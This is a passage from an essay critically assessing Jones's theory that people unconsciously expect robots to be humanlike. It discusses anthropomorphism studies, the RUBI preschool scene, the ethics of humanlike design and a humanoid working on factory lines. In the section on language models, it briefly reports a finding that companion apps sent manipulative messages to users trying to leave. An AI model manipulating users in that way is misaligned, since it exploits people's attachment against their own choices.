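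The same problem is more serious for Jones, because three questions cannot measure an unconscious need. Guingrich and Graziano found that a conscious wish can go with seeing a machine as more human, but their result does not show that an unconscious need makes people imagine such machines in the first place.

*Reflecting the Self* (2026), which is a little closer to Jones's interest in selfhood, examines narcissism in older adults' evaluations of empathic and cold care robots. Feeling recognised by the robot was quite strongly related to anthropomorphism (a coefficient of 0.52). Neither seeking admiration nor treating others as rivals was directly related to it, but people who sought admiration anthropomorphised more to the extent that they felt recognised. This seems to support Jones's comparison of robots to mirrors, though the measures of recognition and anthropomorphism may overlap too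 much for one to explain the other, because a person who feels that a robot recognises them has already begun to treat it as humanlike.

### What people expect a robot to say

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots and described it as an autonomous household helper. The robots came from a database that scores human likeness out of 100. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has an arm with a gripper, scored about 10, the small humanoid Nao scored 46, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman, scored 97. Each participant read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

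Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as thinking, wanting or perceiving. They classed 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot as anthropomorphic, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Appearance had some influence, as the three-factor theory predicts, but the correlation was small (0.176). The study was exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of relationships they tested. They also used only one robot for each level of human likeness, so other differences between the robots could have affected the answers.

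Much of the 64% figure depends on how the explanations were coded, which limits its support for Jones, even though the robot barely looks human and the expectation cannot have come from a face. Only four explanations mentioned the robot's feelings. "The fridge was empty" counted as anthropomorphic because it implied that the robot had perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implied a desire. By the same rule, saying that a thermostat switched on because the room was cold would anthropomorphise the thermostat. Kopecka and Such did not include an ordinary appliance for comparison, so their study cannot show that people expect more human qualities from robots than from other machines that act by themselves.

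Before the main task, participants also chose three words to describe the robot. For the Toyota robot they gave 39 words for robotic characteristics, such as "programmed", and 17 for human ones, such as "friendly". For Nadine they gave 17 robotic words and 44 human ones. Any general bias towards expecting humanlike robots was not strong enough to stop participants from describing a machine-like robot mainly as a machine. Jones could reply that they were already looking at a picture, while the bias she describes concerns what people have in mind beforehand. A study closer to her question would ask people to describe a household robot before showing them one.

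Kopecka and Such compare their results with an earlier study in which people rated robots' minds directly and attributed mental capacities only to robots above a certain level of human likeness. They suggest that people may see a mind in a robot spontaneously but hesitate to say so when asked, as in the dual-process model. They also suggest that describing the robot as autonomous may have already implied that it could process information and pursue goals.

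### Films, videos and earlier beliefs

Researchers could test Jones's suggestion about the influence of popular images without measuring anything unconscious. Küster and colleagues (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, found that exposure to advanced robots influenced people's attitudes towards future artificial intelligence. This supports the general idea that people use the machines they have seen to form views about those they have not met. But Jones's definition includes an expectation that future technology will look or behave like a person, not attitudes towards it.

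In an exploratory analysis from their chatbot study, Guingrich and Graziano looked for the characteristics measured on the first day that best predicted how humanlike people would find Replika. The more cautious of their two statistical models kept six of 29 candidates. Five were beliefs or attitudes about AI, such as whether it has consciousness, and the sixth was the wish to connect. So people's ideas about AI before the study helped predict how humanlike they found the chatbot over the next three weeks. With 78 people in the chatbot group and so many candidates, the exact list may differ in another sample.

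The study did not trace where those beliefs came from. They could have come from films, news, other chatbots or conversations with friends. If stories turned out to be the main source, Jones would be right about their influence, but this would not strengthen her case for an unconscious bias. A survey linking film viewing to expectations would have a further weakness, since people who already like the idea of humanlike robots may watch more films about them.

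### From robots back to people

If the imagined robot is part of a dialogue with ourselves, thinking about humanlike machines should also affect how people think about humans. Jones calls one such effect "reverse anthropomorphism", in which people see themselves as machines. She traces the idea to at least 1747, when the French physician La Mettrie published *L'homme machine*, and she thinks it has encouraged engineers to reduce social life to mechanical parts such as taking turns in a conversation.

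An experiment by Kim and McGill, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, suggests that something like this can happen quickly. Participants who watched a video of a robot dancing were afterwards more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than those who watched a robot moving objects. Seeing a machine behave like a person apparently made viewers treat people as somewhat less human. The three-factor theory can also accommodate this result, because *On seeing human* discusses dehumanisation as the inverse of anthropomorphism.

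Kim and McGill's participants reacted to a robot on a screen, so their experiment shows that robots can affect ideas about people. Jones's theory also requires that people's concerns about being human affect the robots they imagine. Researchers could test this by reminding a randomly chosen half of their participants of death and then asking everyone to invent a robot. If the reminder made the robots more humanlike, Jones would have her first experimental evidence for the link with mortality. That evidence would only be about individuals, so she would need to compare whole societies or periods to show that the same concern explains why the figure of the humanlike robot has lasted for centuries.

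## Robots in use and the debate over humanlike design

Most of the experiments tested people one at a time, with a picture, a video or a single machine. In a school or care home, several people usually deal with a robot together, and they respond to one another as well as to the robot. In 2017, Jones examined such a scene from a California preschool, in which the robot was switched off.

### The robot and the toy pizza

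RUBI was a plump robot about three feet tall, with a head, two arms, a touch screen and a covering of bright yellow cloth. Researchers at the University of California San Diego placed it in the university's preschool for six months in the mid-2000s. When it performed for the children, people controlled it with equipment spread over at least two rooms.

Morana Alač published an analysis of the preschool in 2011 with Javier Movellan and Fumihide Tanaka, who had set up the project. In one scene, a teacher sits on the floor with the lead researcher and two toddlers, trying to interest the girls in plastic food. RUBI stands behind the researcher, switched off. A two-year-old called Greg comes in, looks at the robot and tries to take a toy pizza from the teacher. When she asks whether he wants it, he lets go. She hands it to the researcher, and Greg grabs it from him, ignores the teacher's prompt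 to say thank you and heads for RUBI. The researcher leans over and waves the robot's hand. Greg offers RUBI the pizza, and the researcher says "Thank you!" in a high-pitched voice. He keeps moving the robot and speaking for it while the children put toys in its hand.

Alač and her co-authors believe that RUBI became an agent in this scene. They think a robot's social character depends on where it stands and on how the people around it talk, look and gesture, as well as on its body. They say the group achieved RUBI's change from object to agent, and they deny that the change is just a metaphor. They also ask who was waving the hand, since the researcher moved it but was following Greg's gaze.

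Jones sees people using RUBI as a prop in a dialogue with one another. She argues that the game didn't make RUBI a social being, just as it didn't make the toy a real pizza. The researcher spoke for RUBI, as an adult speaks for a doll. Jones also sees a possible struggle for control. Greg takes an object that interests the adults, the researcher takes charge of the object that interests Greg, and the teacher keeps putting Greg's wishes into words for him. RUBI has no say in this and "remains a voiceless thing".

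Her reading depends on dialogicality, an idea she takes from scholars influenced by the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. It involves taking a personal stance, understanding social life in terms of "I" and "you", and answering for what one does. A robot might take turns, looking at a speaker and replying at the right moment, but Jones would call it truly social only if it took part in dialogue "autonomously and inescapably". Greg is still acquiring the capacity for such dialogue. By asking him to confirm what he wants, the teacher invites him to recognise the wish as his own.

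The transcript can't settle this dispute, because both sides accept what it records but disagree about what an agent is. RUBI was an agent if that means anything that affects what people do, as Jones agrees, but not if an agent must have a point of view. The transcript doesn't establish her account of the power struggle either. She admits that without Greg's tone of voice and body language, it is hard to tell what was going on or whether he was smiling. A video would help with that, but she also holds that the dialogical space between people is unobservable, so no recording could count against her main claim.

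Comparing RUBI with an ordinary doll would show how much the robot contributed. Jones points out that Greg did nothing with RUBI that he could not have done with a doll, although he had met the robot before and may have expected it to start moving. She cites a study in which children aged two and a half to six played with Sony's robot dog AIBO and with a stuffed dog. They showed both similar affection, but AIBO startled them more often, they tried harder to get a response from it, and they mistreated the stuffed dog more. A robot's reactions therefore affect how children treat it, but RUBI was switched off and could not react to Greg.

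Jones also criticises how scholars describe the scene. Alač and her co-authors write that "the robot talks" and call it an interlocutor, a word for someone who speaks. The teacher also uses humanlike language when she calls RUBI "Mama", but she does so as part of a game, whereas the researchers are stating a theory. Jones later counted ways of talking about robots as instances of projective anthropomorphism, which is an unconscious bias. Alač's wording is an awkward example because she chose it deliberately and defended it.

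### Robots that seem social and robots that model the mind

Designers of social robots can aim for the appearance of social intelligence, an approach called functional design, or try to reproduce what lies behind it. Kaspar, a functionally designed robot from the University of Hertfordshire, looks like a boy with a simplified face and plays peekaboo and imitation games with children who have autism or difficulty communicating. Leka, also for autistic children, is a small sphere that displays a happy face when a child gets a task right. Jones takes Leka to suggest that humanlike behaviour may matter more than a humanlike shape. Neither robot needs to work like a human mind. The roboticist Brian Duffy wrote in 2006 that people can perceive free will in a robot "if the fake is good enough".

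In biologically inspired design, engineers try to copy human cognition inside the robot, partly to learn how that cognition works. Brooks, Ferrell and colleagues (1998), who built Cog, wanted to make a flexible general-purpose robot and to understand the human mind. They took humans as their model because nothing else is universally accepted as intelligent. They thought intelligence depends on development, social interaction, a body, and the integration of different abilities, so they gave Cog a humanlike body to study these together.

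In *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition*, Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2018) make the general case for this method. Researchers can systematically vary a robot's body and program, which they can't do with a person. The method can show that a mechanism works, but not that people use it. If a robot learned to reach for a ball in a certain way, researchers would still have to study children to find out whether they learn the same way.

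Only some of Cog's builders were trying to make an artificial person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a member of the team, wrote in *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot* that the aim was a robot that could interact with people in real time, not a conscious one. According to MIT News' *Team building humanoid robot*, Brooks's ultimate goal was to build Commander Data, the humanlike android in *Star Trek*, though he doubted that he would live to see it. His goal supports Jones's suggestion that popular images may prompt people to build humanlike machines. But Brooks knew that he admired Data, so his ambition is not evidence of an unconscious need.

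### Seeing people as machines

Cog's scientific goal makes sense only if a machine could work the way a mind does. Jones associates this assumption with reverse anthropomorphism, and her 2017 paper includes an example of the mechanical view of social life that she thinks it encourages. Tanaka and Movellan wrote in 2006 that a circuit with "a few switches, resistors and capacitors" could provide an index of the quality of a social interaction. Jones replies that nobody can build that quality into a circuit. Her reply is a little unfair, because an index only has to rise and fall with the quality it measures.

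Brooks called humans machines, meaning that they consist of organic molecules whose interactions powerful enough computers could probably imitate. This does not imply that people are simple or that their feelings are unreal.

Jones also sees a paradox in the idea of man as a machine, because anyone who imagines being a thing without an inner life is using an inner life to do it. This is a good answer to someone who denies that people have subjective experience. But Brooks could accept it and still say that the person doing the imagining is made of molecules. Jones opposes him only with her claim about the missing "spark", which she does not argue for.

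### Is anthropomorphism a mistake?

The debate over humanlike design depends partly on whether people who treat a robot as human must believe something false. Sherry Turkle thinks that companion robots give users, especially children and old people, the illusion of a relationship. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, reply that anthropomorphism need not involve any belief about a thing's mind. Someone who lends a friend a saw and warns that it is "a bit temperamental" is advising the friend to go gently and learn how it behaves, without believing that it has moods. They conclude that anthropomorphism is mainly a way of coordinating with things that act unpredictably, and that designers can legitimately use it.

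They also question Turkle's idea that a real emotion is a private state that the face merely displays, which would make a robot's affection fake. They prefer to see emotional expression as a way for two parties to influence each other, which would allow limited but genuine social relationships between people and robots. They add that Turkle's blanket condemnation treats a robot that helps autistic children practise social skills the same as a sex robot with a "rape option". Their alternative, "synthetic ethics", is to study in experiments how people behave with robots, use the results to improve the robots, and learn about human morality in the process.

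The jigsaw example works because both friends know what a jigsaw is. A small child or a person with dementia may not know what a companion robot is, and Damiano and Dumouchel accept that these projections often lead to beliefs, which may be false. They have shown that anthropomorphism is not always a mistake, but this does not settle whether a particular robot deceives a particular user. Turkle could also object to two robots and still judge one much worse than the other.

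In *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, Coeckelbergh (2021) rejects two views of robots. Naive instrumentalists say that a robot is only a tool and that users who see more in it are under an illusion. Some of them would exploit the illusion to make robots more effective, and others would stop designers from creating it. Uncritical posthumanists welcome robots into society as "others" and forget that people made them. Coeckelbergh rejects a compromise because he thinks both groups wrongly treat robots as separate from human life. People design robots, name them and fit them into existing roles. For example, giving a household robot a woman's name helps confirm the expectation that women do the serving.

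Coeckelbergh calls robots "instruments-in-relation" and asks who benefits from them, since a company might use a friendly machine to collect data or sell things. He holds designers responsible for how their robots function and for what they mean to people, though he accepts that nobody can control those meanings completely. He does not decide for or against humanlike robots.

Coeckelbergh's position is close to Jones's, since both look beyond a single user's encounter with a robot. But Coeckelbergh explains a robot's meanings by the customs and interests of particular societies, without assuming a desire common to all humans. Researchers could check his example by recording what people in different countries name their household robots. Jones's word "bias" also keeps some of the instrumentalism that Coeckelbergh criticises, because it suggests that people who expect a humanlike robot are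 mistaken.

### Users, designers and a third term

Axelsson and Shevlin separate users' anthropomorphism from designers' anthropomimesis partly to establish who is responsible when a humanlike robot causes harm. They place more of the responsibility on a user who reacts in an unusual way to a plain machine, and more on a company that has given its robot as many human features as it can. A designer may also be responsible for harm caused by a fairly plain robot if its users are children or people with cognitive impairments.

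Jones's reactive and proactive forms combine who is involved with whether that person acts deliberately, although they look like the same pair. The researcher who spoke for RUBI deliberately treated it as a person, but he was not designing anything at the time. And a designer may give a robot a human feature without thinking about it. Axelsson and Shevlin allow for this but do not consider the designer's intentions.

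Jones's third term, projective anthropomorphism, could help describe designers who make robots humanlike without thinking about it. Suppose an engineer gives a warehouse robot eyes it does not need, and the warehouse staff had expected it to have eyes. Both had the same picture in mind before the robot existed. The distinction between perceiving a robot as humanlike and designing it to be humanlike does not explain where they got that picture, but Jones's term at least names the shared expectation.

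The phrase "projective anthropomorphism" also implies that the expectation is unconscious and comes partly from concerns about being human, and the engineer's habit is not evidence of either. DeFalco (2025), in *Reading Robots*, offers a simpler explanation. Engineers often say that *Star Wars*, Isaac Asimov's novels and Pixar films inspired their robots, and users also take their expectations from robot fiction. "The influence of fiction" would describe most such cases with fewer assumptions. Neither phrase helps to assign responsibility, because no particular person is to blame for a picture of robots that a whole culture shares.

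### Machines that talk

Since Jones wrote, many people have begun to use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, lists 21 risks of treating such systems as human. It groups them by their effects on knowledge, emotions, people's control over their own decisions, moral judgement and institutions. For example, a user may accept a wrong answer because it sounds confident, or feel guilty about neglecting a companion chatbot. An organisation may hide its own part in a decision by saying that "the AI decided". One study in the review found that companion apps sent manipulative messages to users who were trying to say goodbye.

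The review also covers something like Jones's reverse anthropomorphism, which it calls "mechanomorphism". Users who credit a system with intelligence may come to undervalue their own judgement. The evidence for many of these risks is thin because few of the studies varied how humanlike a system seemed, so it is hard to tell whether the humanlike presentation caused the harm.

Freire and colleagues advise designers to avoid humanlike cues whose social implications go beyond what the system needs to do its job. A friendly persona might suit customer service but cause trouble in therapy, where users may rely on it more. They also recommend telling users that they are dealing with an AI, though people may still respond to it as human, as Turkle did with Cog. The effects of other measures are hard to predict. In one experiment, a system that called itself "I" seemed no more human overall than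 one that called itself "the system". In another study, students thought Amazon's assistant Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it after spending a week learning to program it.

Most of these measures affect people who already use a system. Jones describes expectations that form earlier, so the review's advice on language is more relevant to them. The advice is that researchers, companies and journalists should describe what a system does without implying that it has a mind.

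Language models also make Jones's reading of RUBI harder to apply. She could say that RUBI's voice belonged to the researcher, but a robot with a language model produces its own replies. To deny that it is truly social, she would have to show that it takes no stance of its own, and fluent conversation could make that hard to judge.

### A humanoid on the production line

In the 2021 article, Jones remarked that the humanoid form is impractical for many workplace robots, yet people seem unable to resist depicting them that way. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robot was Apptronik's Apollo 2, working at plants in Hungary and Germany, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). It took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed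 and placed them in the matching containers.

This shows that a humanoid can do useful factory work, which makes Jones's remark less convincing than it was in 2021. It does not show that the humanoid shape was the best choice. To test that, engineers would need to give the same job to a pair of arms on a fixed or wheeled base. The project was also only a proof of concept. Its 96% success rate still means four failures in every hundred attempts, and the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the task took or whether it kept up with the line.

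Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for an earlier Google model. The humanoid Apollo succeeded in 68.4% of attempts to pick things up from a table and 45.7% from the floor, while a pair of ordinary robot arms had a 74.2% success rate in general picking and placing. The tasks were not identical, and Google has since released a better model, so this is only weak evidence for the simpler machine.

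The usual engineering argument for humanoids is that people built stairs, shelves and tools to suit human bodies, so a robot of the same shape can use them without alterations. This is a sensible reason to build one, and it doesn't depend on unconscious bias. The argument supports some human features more than others. A robot may need hands to use human tools and legs to climb stairs, but a face helps with neither. A robot on a flat factory floor may not need legs, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes wheeled robots as better suited to indoor work and humanoids as possibly better on uneven ground.

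Jones's article would prompt designers to ask why they had already expected a robot to be humanlike before deciding what it was for. It does not give them design rules or tell them whether to build humanlike robots. DeFalco recommends a similar approach called "hermeneutic design", in which designers interpret a robot the way critics interpret a film. One of her examples is *I Am Mother* (2019), in which a huge metal robot with a gentle female voice raises a child. A team that had chosen a similar voice for a care robot could ask whether patients understand it better than other voices, or whether the team had just assumed that a carer would sound like a woman.
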